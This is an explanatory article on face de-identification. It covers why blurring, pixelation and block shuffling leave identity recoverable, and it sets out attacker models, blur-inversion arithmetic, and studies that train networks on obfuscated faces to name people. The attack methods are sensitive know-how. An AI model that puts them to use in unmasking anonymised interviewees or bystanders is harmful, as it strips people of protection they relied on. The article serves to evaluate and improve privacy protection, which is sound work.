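# Why blurred, pixelated and shuffled faces can be recovered, and what removes identity from a face image

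## What hiding a face means, and how recovery is measured

Face de-identification means changing a picture or video so that nobody can tell who is in it, while the rest stays useful. According to *Face De-Identification*, a survey of 112 methods by Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), the change has to prevent both people and face recognition programs from identifying the person. The survey traces the field to the 1990s, when Turk and Pentland demonstrated automatic face recognition (1991) and the first method designed to hide faces appeared (1996). Some methods act before or during the photograph, using patterned eyeglass frames or optics that never form an identifiable face. The most widely used methods alter the image file afterwards. The unprotected original is called the *clear image*, and the method's output is the *protected image*.

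Google Street View made face blurring familiar. Soon after it launched in May 2007, people found their number plates in its images, or the view through their own windows. According to Privacy International's *Google Street View challenges idea of privacy in public places*, Google began taking removal requests that August and later began blurring faces and plates automatically. Google now tells users that after blurring "the individual or the vehicle cannot be identified".

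Broadcasters hide the faces of people who speak on condition of anonymity. The BBC's editorial guidelines, quoted in its case study for the non-profit Partnership on AI (2024), call for the face and hair to be thoroughly blurred or obscured, and advise that "Blurring is preferable to pixelation as the latter can be reversed." This implies that blurring can't be reversed, which is disputed. For a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members do not disclose their identity outside meetings, the BBC gave interviewees synthetic faces instead of blurring or pixelating them, as Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* describes.

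Researchers who share recordings also need to hide faces. The UK Data Service's *Anonymisation for image, audio and video data* lists facial features among the direct identifiers, alongside voices and signatures, and suggests blurring, pixelation or cropping. Social media users hide themselves or bystanders before uploading a photograph.

The choice of method has legal weight in the EU because data protection law there does not cover anonymous data. Under Recital 26 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the technology. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issues official guidance on the GDPR. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation,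 require the likelihood of identification to be insignificant, though not necessarily zero. They also warn that this likelihood usually rises as techniques improve, and that data once considered anonymous can become personal data again. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data in their negotiating position on a wider revision of the EU's digital rules, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A publisher or an archive therefore has to consider what a capable attacker could do with the picture, now and in the foreseeable future.

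### How a face recogniser works

A modern recogniser takes four steps. First, a detector such as RetinaFace finds the box around each face. Next, the software aligns the face by rotating the picture until the eyes are level, cropping it, and scaling it to a standard size, often 224 by 224 pixels. A neural network then turns the aligned face into an *embedding*, a list of typically 128 or 512 numbers. Finally, the software compares this embedding with those of a set of pictures of known people, called the *gallery*.

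The third step carries most of the weight. During training, the network sees many photographs of many people, and the training procedure adjusts it until photographs of one person give embeddings that lie close together and photographs of different people give embeddings that lie far apart. FaceNet and ArcFace are two widely used networks of this kind. A common measure of closeness is the cosine distance between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

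d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

Older recognisers worked the same way with simpler mathematics. Eigenfaces, the 1991 system, subtracts an average face from each picture and describes what remains as a weighted mix of patterns learnt from a training set, using the weights as the embedding.

Blurring or masking a face may also stop a detector from finding it. This gives little protection, because an attacker can draw a box around the face by hand. Careful experiments therefore exclude this effect. For example, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024), in *Fantômas*, ran face detection once on the clear images and switched it off in later steps wherever they could.

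### Two ways to score a match

*Identification accuracy* is the share of protected or restored images that the recogniser matches to the right person in the gallery. Suppose the gallery holds one clear photograph of each of 200 people, and an attacker has one blurred photograph of each. The recogniser returns the closest match for every blurred face. If it returns the right person 150 times, identification accuracy is 75%. Guessing would score 0.5%. Some studies also count a success when the right person is among the five or ten closest matches, since a short list still helps an investigator who can check it.

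The score depends on the gallery as well as on the method. In a large gallery almost everyone has a near-double, so recognition accuracy falls even if the protection is no better. Hanisch, Todt and colleagues argue in *A False Sense of Privacy* that researchers have copied their tests from face recognition, where a large set of people who are hard to tell apart makes the test difficult. The same set makes it easier for a method that hides faces to score well, so they recommend small sets of people who are easy to tell apart.

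The example also assumes that everyone in the blurred pictures is in the gallery, which researchers call closed-set recognition. In open-set recognition, the person may not be in the gallery, so the recogniser needs a way to return no match. It accepts two faces as the same person only if the distance between them is below a threshold. The *false acceptance rate* (FAR) is the proportion of pairs of faces from different people that the recogniser accepts as the same person at a given threshold.

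A lower FAR requires a stricter threshold. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) reports that ArcFace needs a distance below 0.76 for a FAR of 1 in 1,000, below 0.69 for 1 in 10,000, and below 0.62 for 1 in 100,000. Two photographs at a distance of 0.70 therefore match only at the loosest of these thresholds. Thresholds differ between networks, and AdaFace, another recogniser, reaches a FAR of 1 in 1,000 at 0.80.

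If a camera checks a passer-by against a watchlist of 100,000 other people, a false accept rate (FAR) of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 produces about one. Police would want the stricter setting, but it also rejects more true matches, which makes any method of hiding faces look more effective. A claim that a method defeats recognition therefore means little without the FAR used in the test.

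### Naming the person and restoring the picture

An attacker may want a name or a face, and the two kinds of recovery can come apart.

An attacker can name the person by comparing the protected image with a gallery, without seeing what the face looked like. An image that is unreadable to a human viewer can still yield an embedding close to the right one. An attacker can also turn the protected image back into something close to the clear one, which is called *reversal*. This can work by undoing the operation, by filling in lost detail from what is generally true of faces, or by both.

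Reversal is often a step towards naming the person, since the attacker can pass the restored face to an ordinary recogniser. Todt and colleagues judged restored pictures by whether a recogniser could identify the person, not by how closely the pixels matched the original. This matters because software that fills in a face from general knowledge can produce a sharp, convincing picture of somebody else. Naming by software requires a gallery that includes the victim, but someone who knows the victim can recognise them in a restored picture without any software. For an interviewee in a documentary, that could be a neighbour or an employer.

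### What the attacker knows

The weakest attacker runs an ordinary recogniser on the protected image and compares the result with clear photographs, making no allowance for the protection. Newton, Sweeney and Malin called this *naive recognition* in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images* (2003; journal version 2005). It is still the standard test in much of the literature, and Hanisch and colleagues explain why it overstates protection. Suppose a method cuts every face into blocks and rearranges them in the same order. A recogniser that has only seen normal faces will fail, so the method will seem to protect well, but anyone who works out the order can put the blocks back.

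Newton and colleagues also tested *parrot recognition*, in which the attacker applies the same protection to the gallery pictures before comparing them. They ran Eigenfaces on portraits of 200 people from a US Army collection. With a bar over the eyes, naive recognition picked the right person 2% of the time. When they put the same bar on the gallery pictures and retrained Eigenfaces on faces with the bar, accuracy rose to 100%. Covering the whole face protected against both attacks.

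The 100% in the parrot test came from matching each photograph with an identical copy, bar included. Newton and colleagues used copies so that the recogniser's own weaknesses would not be mistaken for protection. The result proves that a bar leaves enough of the face to tell 200 people apart, but it does not measure how often an attacker with a different photograph of the victim would succeed. Even without any protection, Eigenfaces scored only a little over 70% at matching two portraits taken within five minutes of each other.

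Later researchers strengthened the parrot attacker by retraining modern recognisers on protected faces, as Hanisch and colleagues recommend. They assume that an attacker will usually learn which method is in use, much as cryptographers assume that an enemy knows the cipher but not the key.

The strongest of the three attackers trains a neural network on thousands of pairs of images, each a clear face and its protected version, to turn protected faces back into clear ones. The attacker then applies the network to the victim's protected picture and runs an ordinary face recogniser on the result. The training images need not include the victim.

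Such pairs are easy to make, because the attacker can run the method on photographs already in hand. Todt and colleagues give the example of a social media site that hides faces automatically. The attacker uploads a large public collection of portraits and downloads the protected versions, which gives them a training set without learning how the site's method works. If the operator keeps the method private so that the attacker cannot run it, the attacker must guess the method and imitate it. Todt and colleagues found that a network trained on one method does badly on another.

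Some developers now run this test on their own work. *FaceAnonyMixer* (2025), which proposes a way to generate substitute faces, tests it against an attacker who trains an image translation model on pairs, and reports that the attacker could not recover identities.

Researchers disagree about whether training on pairs is the best test. In *Fantômas*, Todt and colleagues favour it because recognisers were never built for protected images. Hanisch and colleagues, a team that includes everyone who wrote *Fantômas*, consider retraining the recogniser the more direct way to find out whether identifying information remains. A method that withstands only one of these attacks does not deserve much confidence, because a real attacker can try both.

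### The kinds of method

*Obfuscation* changes the pixels to make the face hard to recognize but leaves much of its information in the image. *Removal* deletes the identifying information or overwrites it with data that do not depend on the person. The common methods differ in how much information about the original face they leave.

| Class of method | Example | What remains of the clear face |
|---|---|---|
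| Averaging neighbouring pixels | Pixelation, which gives each square block its average colour | The local averages |
| Shuffling | Block permutation, which moves square blocks of the face to new positions | Every pixel, in a different place |
| Adding noise | DP Snow, which turns a share of the pixels grey | The untouched pixels |
| Covering part of the face | A black bar over the eyes | Everything outside the bar |
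| Averaging several people | k-Same, which blends *k* similar faces into one | A share of one in *k* |
| Covering the whole face | A solid black box | Nothing inside the box |
| Generating a new face in the gap | DeepPrivacy, which draws a face to fit the pose and background | The pose and the surroundings |
| Editing the original face | Face swapping | Whatever the model carries over, such as the expression |

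The top four rows of the table are obfuscation, although a bar does delete the part it covers. A black box is removal, and so is a new face from a generator that never sees the original. The average of several people's faces is harder to classify because it includes the victim's own face. The edited face is also harder to classify because the model starts from the original. The table leaves out tools such as Fawkes, which try to mislead recognition software by adding changes too faint to notice and leave the person recognizable to human viewers.

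Todt and colleagues tested fifteen methods against the same attack, using paired images, and traced much of the recovery to information that the methods had obfuscated but left in the file. Their explanation implies that an attacker can recover an identity that a method has only obfuscated, but not one that it has removed.

A fair test of the claim has to classify the methods by what they do to the file before anyone looks at the recovery results. Otherwise, any method that fails to hide identity could be labeled an obfuscation afterward, and no experiment could count against the claim.

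## What averaging and shuffling do to the information in a picture

Todt and colleagues describe two ways to reverse a protected image. *Inversion* undoes the operation, and *reconstruction* fills in lost detail. If the operation lost no information, inversion can return the clear image exactly. Reconstruction relies on regularities across faces, such as the predictable position of the eyes and the fact that both are usually the same colour. A reconstruction always differs a little from the original. A neural network trained to restore protected faces combines inversion and reconstruction, so nobody can tell from its output alone which parts it recovered and which it guessed.

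How far inversion can go depends on the arithmetic of the method, and four pixels are enough to show why.

### Four pixels

Suppose a row of four grey pixels has the values 10, 50, 200 and 120, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The row wraps around, so the first and last pixels are neighbours.

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. In the row (10, 50, 200, 120), the two end pixels are treated as neighbours. With a weight of 0.6 on the pixel and 0.2 on each neighbour, the first pixel becomes 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 120 = 40, and the whole row becomes (40, 72, 154, 114). The blurred row looks flatter, but an attacker who knows the weights has four equations for the four original pixels, with exactly one solution.

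The quickest way to solve them is to describe the row by its patterns instead of its pixels. The blur multiplies each pattern by a fixed factor.

| Pattern | Clear row | Blurred row | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four pixels | 95 | 95 | 1 |
| Pixel 1 minus pixel 3 | −190 | −114 | 0.6 |
| Pixel 2 minus pixel 4 | −70 | −42 | 0.6 |
| Alternation: pixels 1 and 3 minus pixels 2 and 4, divided by 4 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

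Dividing each blurred value by its factor gives 95, −190, −70 and 10 again, and only the row (10, 50, 200, 120) produces those four values.

The division also enlarges errors. If the attacker receives 41 instead of 40 for the first blurred value, the same calculation returns (12.3, 49, 200.7, 119). The finest pattern a row of pixels can hold is one that alternates from pixel to pixel, and any error in that pattern grows fivefold, because 1 / 0.2 = 5.

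Other weights can destroy the alternation. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 multiply it by zero, so the rows (10, 50, 200, 120) and (0, 60, 190, 130) both blur to (47.5, 77.5, 142.5, 112.5). Whether an attacker can invert a blur therefore depends on its weights.

Shuffling only reorders the values. Our row might become (200, 10, 120, 50), and anyone who knows the order can restore the original exactly. Without the order, an attacker has 24 possibilities to try for four pixels and vastly more for a real picture. But if a method uses the same order for every picture, the attacker can work out the order from examples.

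Pixelating the row in pairs gives (30, 30, 160, 160). The row (0, 60, 120, 200) gives the same result. On this scale, 61 pairs of whole numbers average 30 and 191 pairs average 160, so 11,651 different rows produce these values. No calculation on (30, 30, 160, 160) alone can determine which one was the original.

A black box turns the row into (0, 0, 0, 0), and it does the same to every other row.

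### How a Gaussian blur treats coarse and fine detail

Most software blurs faces with a Gaussian filter, which gives a neighbouring pixel at distance *x* a weight proportional to exp(−x²/2σ²), where σ, measured in pixels, sets the width of the blur. As with the row of four, it helps to describe the picture by its patterns, because any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark. Vision researchers measure how fine a wave is in *cycles per face*, the number of times it repeats across the width of the face.

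The blur leaves each wave in its place and multiplies its strength by

H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

where *f* is the frequency in cycles per pixel. On a face 224 pixels wide, a wave of 8 cycles per face has f = 8/224. If σ = 5, the exponent is −2π² × 25 × (8/224)² = −0.63, and the wave keeps 53% of its strength.

| Cycles per face | Kept at σ = 5 | Kept at σ = 8 | Kept at σ = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 90% | 29% |
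| 4 | 85% | 67% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 53% | 20% | under 0.001% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |
| 32 | 0.004% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The two stronger blurs are close to settings that people use. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a software collection of face de-identification methods, by default averages over a square 51 pixels wide and derives σ from that width. OpenCV, a widely used image library, would set σ to 8 for that square. The other blur's σ, 28, is an eighth of the width of the face. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues, 2020) used that proportion on surveillance pictures, if its "radius" means σ, as it does in the image library PIL.

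H never reaches zero, so in exact arithmetic an attacker could divide every wave by its factor and recover the clear image. But image files usually store each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so saving the picture shifts each value by up to half a grey level. The strongest wave that such a file can hold swings about 127 levels either side of mid-grey. With σ = 5 and 32 cycles per face, the blur shrinks it to about 0.005 of a level, so it is lost in the rounding error.

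By the same calculation, a wave of full strength falls below half a grey level at about 24 cycles per face. Most facial detail is much fainter, and a wave of 5 levels falls below that limit at about 15 cycles. The limit is not sharp, because a faint wave can still change the rounded value of some pixels, and an attacker can combine evidence from many pixels. Greater precision would help the attacker only a little, since a file with levels 256 times finer would raise the limit for the strongest wave from about 24 cycles to about 34.

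The effect of a blur depends on σ relative to the width of the face. A blur of 5 pixels that leaves a large portrait recognizable can make a small face in the background of the same picture unrecognizable.

### Which detail identifies a person

Rounding does not necessarily make a moderate blur safe, because research on human vision places much of a face's identity in coarser detail. Nasanen (1999), in *Spatial frequency bandwidth used in the recognition of facial images*, added noise of one fineness at a time to pictures of faces and found that noise at 8 to 13 cycles per face width disturbed recognition most. Later reviews commonly give a band of 8 to 16 cycles.

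Harmon and Julesz made an early estimate that 2.5 cycles per face could be enough, according to *Depth Structure from Asymmetric Shading Supports Face Discrimination*. Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999) collected the earlier results in *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers* and found estimates from 1 cycle to more than 25. They suggested that the estimates varied because the experiments had used different tasks and filtering had left different amounts of information in the pictures.

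They showed observers filtered photographs of ten people the observers knew well, and compared the results with those of a calculated "ideal observer" that uses all the available information. When the pictures kept only a narrow band of frequencies, one observer could identify the faces only around 8.8 cycles per face, and another only around 8.8 and 17.5. The ideal observer could identify them in every band, from 1.1 to 70 cycles per face. A face that people cannot recognise may therefore still hold enough information for software to recognise it.

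Computer tests also show that coarse and middle spatial frequencies carry identity. In *Preferred Spatial Frequencies for Human Face Processing*, Keil, Lapedriza and colleagues (2008) shrank photographs of 55 people step by step from 64 × 64 pixels to 10 × 10. At each size they calculated how well one person's pictures separated from everyone else's. All three measures they used peaked at about 37 × 37 pixels, or roughly 16 cycles per face.

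In *How Unique Is a Face*, Balazia, Happy and colleagues (2021) shrank pictures to 36 × 36 pixels, enlarged them again and passed them to a face recognition network. On 9,164 photographs of 1,680 people, their score for how well the network separates people fell from 0.564 to 0.560. A score of 0.5 means no separation at all, so losses look smaller in this score than they are. In the underlying measure of separation, the loss was about 5% on that collection and 29% on a collection of 40 people.

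Modern recognisers also rely most on coarse detail. In *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, Huber and Damer (2024) removed one band of frequencies at a time from both pictures in a pair and measured how much the recogniser's similarity score changed. In their example pairs of faces 112 pixels wide, removing bands from 1 to 28 cycles changed the score most, and removing those from 40 to 56 cycles changed it much less. In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) applied the method to seven recognisers and 24,000 pairs, and the lowest frequencies mattered most in all seven. The method only measures the effect of removing one band, so it does not prove that a recogniser could work from the lowest frequencies alone.

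The same experiments suggest that blurring may not protect everyone equally. In the recogniser that Huber and colleagues trained on a balanced set of faces, low frequencies mattered most for African faces, and higher frequencies mattered more for Asian faces than for others. They did not test blurred pictures, but if the pattern holds there, the same blur would leave more of the information the recogniser uses in an African face than in other faces.

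The number of blocks in a pixelated picture limits the detail it can keep. Keil and colleagues explain that a picture *N* pixels wide can hold waves of at most *N*/2 cycles across its width. *FDeID-Toolbox* defaults to 16-pixel blocks, which divide a 224-pixel face into 14 × 14 blocks and keep waves of up to 7 cycles. A mosaic of 8 × 8 blocks keeps waves of up to 4 cycles.

Both limits lie below the band that people use best, but coarser waves also carry information about identity. According to *The role of high spatial frequencies in face perception* (2013), a reprint of a 1983 paper, people recognised faces much less accurately from waves of up to 5 cycles alone than from finer waves alone. When the split was at 8 cycles, they recognised faces almost as accurately from the finer waves as from the coarser ones.

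Pixelation also removes less information than it appears to. The edges of the blocks add fine detail that was not in the face, and this detail distracts viewers. Harmon and Julesz found that viewers recognised pixelated portraits better after blurring smoothed the edges.

### Whether a blur is reversible

The Meta paper *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) treats full-precision Gaussian blur as a one-to-one map, meaning no two clear images produce the same blurred image. This seems incompatible with the view of Dietlmeier and colleagues that strong Gaussian blurs "simply remove all high-frequency components", and that no deblurring tool can therefore bring the detail back.

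Mahloujifar and colleagues describe each person *k* by a distribution P_k over possible pictures of that person, from different angles and in different light. They compare two people with the *Rényi divergence*, D_α(P_k, P_l), which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The number α sets how heavily the divergence weights pictures that are common for one person and rare for the other. If M is the method that protects the pictures, M(P_k) is the distribution of person *k*'s protected pictures.

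They state four results, for any two people *k* and *l*:

- **Blur.** If M is one-to-one, then D_α(M(P_k), M(P_l)) = D_α(P_k, P_l). The protected pictures of two people are exactly as easy to tell apart as the clear ones.
- **Cropping**, their word for a solid black box. Here D_α(M(P_k), M(P_l)) = 0, because everybody's protected picture is the same.
- **Pixelation.** Here D_α(M(P_k), M(P_l)) ≤ D_α(P_k, P_l). A mosaic never makes two people easier to tell apart, and it may make them harder to tell apart.
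- **Pixelation with random noise of standard deviation *s* on each block.** Here D_α(M(P_k), M(P_l)) ≤ αW₂(P_k, P_l)²/s², where W₂ measures how far the clear pictures of one person lie from those of the other. More noise lowers the ceiling.

The result for blur applies to any one-to-one operation, including shuffling in a fixed order, but some kinds of averaging are not one-to-one. Averaging with the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 gave two different rows of pixels the same blurred values, and a filter that gives equal weight to 51 neighbouring pixels erases any wave that repeats every 51 pixels.

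How well a mosaic hides a person depends on who else that person has to blend in with, so the inequality for pixelation does not determine how much protection a mosaic gives. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the extreme case of one person whose picture is always black and another whose picture is always white. A mosaic leaves these two as distinct as before. In the four-pixel example, (10, 50, 200, 120) and (0, 60, 120, 200) become the same mosaic, but (10, 50, 100, 60) becomes (30, 30, 80, 80) and stays distinct from both.

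Rounding settles the disagreement because it gives many different inputs the same output. Once the software saves a blurred picture in whole numbers, the equals sign in the result for blur becomes "less than or equal to", as for pixelation. How much the divergence drops depends on the strength of the blur.

On a 224-pixel face, a blur with σ = 5 leaves about half of the strength at 8 cycles per face and some of it at 16, so inverting the blur can recover most of the coarse detail. With σ = 28, nothing finer than about 4 cycles per face survives, so Dietlmeier and colleagues are right that the detail is gone at this strength. Mahloujifar and colleagues are right about the mathematical operation, and about mild blurs in practice.

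Neither position shows that a strong blur makes a face anonymous. Dietlmeier and colleagues conclude that blurring lets researchers release surveillance datasets safely, but the blurred images still contain the waves below 4 cycles. They add that Google has blurred faces in Street View since 2009 without a major deblurring incident. That is weak evidence, because someone who identified a passer-by would have little reason to announce it.

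Real software rounds more than once. According to Mahloujifar and colleagues, PIL approximates a Gaussian blur with three passes along the rows and three along the columns, rounding after each. They still partly reversed its blurs on both faces and characters, but measured the recovery only on digits and number plates because they did not want to identify real people. Characters are easier to recover than faces. Gold and colleagues found broad agreement that people read letters from waves of about 2 to 6 cycles per letter, so a blur that leaves a digit recoverable may still destroy much of what distinguishes one face from another.

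### How little information it takes to name someone

Naming a person takes far less information than restoring the picture. A *bit* is the amount of information that halves the number of candidates, so picking one person out of *N* equally likely candidates takes log₂ *N* bits. Todt and colleagues tested their attacks on 300 people, and picking one of them takes about 8.2 bits. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, and picking one person out of that many takes about 33 bits.

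Small facts quickly narrow down who someone is. EFF, a US digital rights group, estimated that the description a web browser sends of itself to every site carries about 10.5 bits on average, so only one in 1,500 other users shares it. An attacker who knows that a blurred face belongs to one of 30 employees needs about 5 bits from the picture to identify the person.

An 8 × 8 mosaic with three colour channels per block and 8 bits per channel can hold 8 × 8 × 3 × 8 = 1,536 bits. Picking one person out of 300 takes about 8 bits, which is about half of one per cent of that.

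The 1,536 bits are a ceiling, and most of them do not concern identity. Neighbouring blocks of a face resemble each other, and much of the rest records the light, the pose and the background. A mosaic of a single block holds 24 bits, which is more than 8.2, but nobody could pick one of 300 people from an average colour that changes with the lamp in the room. What counts is the mutual information between the person X and the picture Y:

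I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the attacker's uncertainty about who the person is before seeing the picture, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The picture reduces this uncertainty only to the extent that pictures of different people differ more than pictures of the same person do.

Nobody knows this figure well even for clear faces. Balazia and colleagues found published estimates ranging from 2.6 bits, enough to tell about 6 people apart, to 55 bits, far more than needed to tell apart everyone in the world. Daugman (2023) argues in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* that faces have limited randomness because their features sit in roughly the same places and their two halves mirror each other.

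Daugman gives the example of a face recogniser with a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000. A group of 38 people contains 703 possible pairs, and the probability that the recogniser tells every pair apart is 0.999 to the power of 703, or 0.495. It will therefore more likely than not mistake at least two people for each other. A match is also always probabilistic. Hayes (2014) points out in *Uniquely Me!* that nobody can prove a fingerprint is unique without comparing it with everyone else's.

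Picking one person out of 275 takes only 8.1 bits, and coarse traits such as hair colour can supply some of them. Dietlmeier and colleagues discount an earlier study that had matched blurred and pixelated faces, partly because it involved only 275 people and probably relied on such traits. The small number of people does limit what the study proves about large galleries, but it does not show that a blurred face is safe from someone who already has a short list.

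### What knowledge of faces can add

Mahloujifar and colleagues write the attacker's task as a search for the picture that, after the same protection, comes closest to the protected image *y*:

x* = argmin_x ‖y − G(x)‖

Here G is the protection applied to the picture. The search recovers something close to the clear image from a mild blur but not from a mosaic, because a vast number of pictures fit a mosaic perfectly. The mosaic itself is one of them, since pixelating it again changes nothing.

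An attacker who knows what faces look like can rank the candidates. In the language of probability, such knowledge is a *prior*, and Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence:

P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) × P(x)

The prior, P(x), is how common a face like *x* is. With a mosaic, P(y | x) is 1 for every picture that fits the mosaic and 0 for all others, so the ranking of those that fit depends only on the prior.

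The row (30, 30, 160, 160) has 11,651 possible originals. Suppose that in every row the attacker has seen before, the second pixel was 40 levels brighter than the first and the third was 80 levels brighter than the fourth. Only (10, 50, 200, 120) fits both the averages and this rule, so if the original follows the rule, the attacker recovers it exactly. If the original is instead (0, 60, 120, 200), the mosaic is the same and the attacker arrives at the same answer, which is now wrong but looks just as convincing.

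Restoration software works from its input, so if two people have the same protected image, it draws the same face for both, or chooses at random in the same way. Information theory states this as an inequality:

I(X; restored picture) ≤ I(X; protected picture)

Processing the protected picture alone cannot give an attacker more information about who X is than the picture already holds. Dietlmeier and colleagues similarly say that super-resolution, which sharpens small pictures, only "hallucinate[s]" plausible detail and so cannot reveal the true face.

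Their conclusion goes too far, because a restored face can also show information that was already in the protected image. An ordinary recogniser is trained on clear faces and may extract little from a mosaic, even one that contains the 8 bits it needs. A network that has learnt how mosaics correspond to faces can turn those bits into features the recogniser can use, such as the shape of the jaw or the distance between the eyes. Identification accuracy then rises without any increase in information. The invented parts of the face may be wrong, but the recogniser can still find the right person if the parts that came from the mosaic outweigh them.

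An attacker whose training pictures or gallery include the victim also has information about that particular person. This information helps only if something in the protected image links the image to those pictures. A black box over the whole face leaves no such link in the area it covers, so the attacker has to look for one in the hair, clothes or surroundings.

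## Recognising a blurred or pixelated face without restoring it

An attacker who only wants a name can skip restoration and train a recogniser on protected faces.

### From a protected picture to a name

The attacker starts with labelled photographs of the people who might be in the protected picture, for instance from their social media profiles. Applying the same blur or mosaic to these photographs gives a training set of protected pictures, each with the right name attached. A neural network takes in one protected picture at a time and computes a score *z* for every name on the list. A formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

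p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training adjusts the network to reduce −log p_t, where p_t is the probability it assigns to the right name. With 530 names, this penalty is about 6.3 if the network gives every name the same probability, and about 0.1 if it gives the right name a probability of 0.9. The network improves by picking up patterns that recur in one person's protected pictures and differ from everyone else's. In a mosaic, one such pattern might be the brightness of the blocks over the eyes relative to those over the forehead. Nobody has to specify these patterns in advance or understand them.

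The attacker then feeds in the victim's protected picture. The most probable name is the top-1 guess, and the five most probable names make up the top-5 list.

A network like this can only choose among the people it was trained on. An attacker can instead train a network to compute embeddings for both clear and protected pictures, so that the embedding of a blurred photograph is close to those of clear photographs of the same person. The attacker can then compare that embedding with any gallery in the usual way.

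### Viewers who know the face

People can recognise protected faces without any software. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring on Masking the Identity*, Lander, Bruce and Hill (2001) showed viewers short television clips and still images of famous people with pixelated or blurred faces. Viewers still recognised some of them, and did better with moving images than with stills. *Pixelating Familiar People in the Media* (Demanet, Dhont and colleagues, 2007) reports that viewers identified 55% of the pixelated faces that were 10 blocks wide and 78% of those 20 blocks wide.

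Demanet and colleagues then tested how much the hair and clothes help. They showed 36 people head-and-shoulders photographs of 90 celebrities and 90 strangers for three seconds each. The mosaic was 8, 14 or 20 blocks wide from ear to ear and covered the face, the whole head or the entire person. They excluded from each participant's results any celebrity that participant could not name from the clear photograph.

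When the mosaic covered only the face, participants recognised at least 45% of the celebrities, even at 8 blocks. Across all conditions they recognised 55%, and they wrongly put a name to 8% of the strangers. With 20 blocks, recognition was the same however much of the person the mosaic covered. With 8 blocks, participants relied more on what lay outside the mosaic, so extending it over the hair made recognition harder, and extending it over the shoulders and clothes made it harder still.

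Participants had no list of names to choose from, which makes their task harder than that of most software attacks, but they had years of exposure to these faces. Demanet and colleagues point out that journalists usually judge a mosaic by eye, although they do not know the person and so cannot tell whether a friend would recognise them. The results may also apply to people who are not famous. *Masking the identities of celebrities and personally familiar individuals* (2017) reports that masking worked no better for people whom the participants knew personally than for celebrities, and that even the strongest masking did not fully prevent recognition.

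### Applying the mosaic to the gallery

The first software attacks of this kind used parrot recognition, in which the attacker applies the same protection to the gallery pictures as was applied to the victim's picture. Newton and colleagues tested bars over the eyes, mosaics and a filter that turns every pixel black or white, and concluded that none of these stopped face recognition software.

In *Model-Based Face De-Identification* (2006), Gross, Sweeney and colleagues used two different portraits of each person, whereas Newton and colleagues had compared identical copies. They took 275 people from the same US Army collection, trained Eigenfaces on 30% of them, and tried to identify the rest. The attacker did not need to know the size of the mosaic's blocks, because the program measured it by counting runs of nearly identical pixels along the rows and columns and taking the most common length.

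Without any adaptation, Eigenfaces still picked the right person 40% of the time when the blocks were 8 pixels wide. When the program applied the same mosaic to the gallery, Eigenfaces scored higher than it did on clear portraits at every block size except the largest. Gross and colleagues do not explain why, but the mosaic probably helped because averaging evens out small differences between two portraits, such as a slight misalignment, which Eigenfaces handles badly. If so, the gain came from a weakness of the old recogniser, and there is no reason to expect a mosaic to improve the scores of a modern one.

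### Training a network on protected faces

In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) trained a separate neural network for each protection method, directly on protected pictures, and tested it on pictures that were not in the training set. They assumed that the attacker knows which method is in use and has clear pictures of everyone who might appear, as the operator of a social network would.

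The researchers used two collections of faces. The AT&T collection has ten greyscale pictures of each of 40 people, and they trained on eight of each person's pictures and tested on the other two. FaceScrub consists of celebrity photographs from online articles. The researchers could still download 66,033 of these, showing 530 people, and converted them to greyscale at 224 × 224 pixels. They kept ten pictures of each person for testing, which left about 115 per person for training.

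| People | Protection | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Chance | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 40 | None | 95.0% | 100% |
| 40 | Mosaic, 16-pixel blocks | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 40 | YouTube's face blur | 57.8% | 85.8% |
| 530 | Chance | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 530 | None | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| 530 | Mosaic, 8-pixel blocks | 65.3% | 79.1% |
| 530 | Mosaic, 16-pixel blocks | 57.6% | 72.2% |
| 530 | P3, threshold 20 | 40.0% | 58.4% |
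| 530 | P3, threshold 1 | 17.4% | 34.8% |

On the AT&T pictures, 16-pixel blocks reduce a face to a grid of 6 by 7. The network still did as well as on clear pictures, since accuracies of 95% and 96.3% differ by one picture out of 80. On FaceScrub, where the same blocks leave a grid of 14 by 14, the mosaic lowered the attacker's accuracy by about 18 percentage points.

To test YouTube's blur, McPherson and colleagues uploaded the AT&T pictures as a video, used the site's automatic face blurring and downloaded the result. They did not know how the blur worked, and its output varied from frame to frame even when the picture stayed the same. Their network identified more than half of the blurred faces, none of which the researchers could identify by sight.

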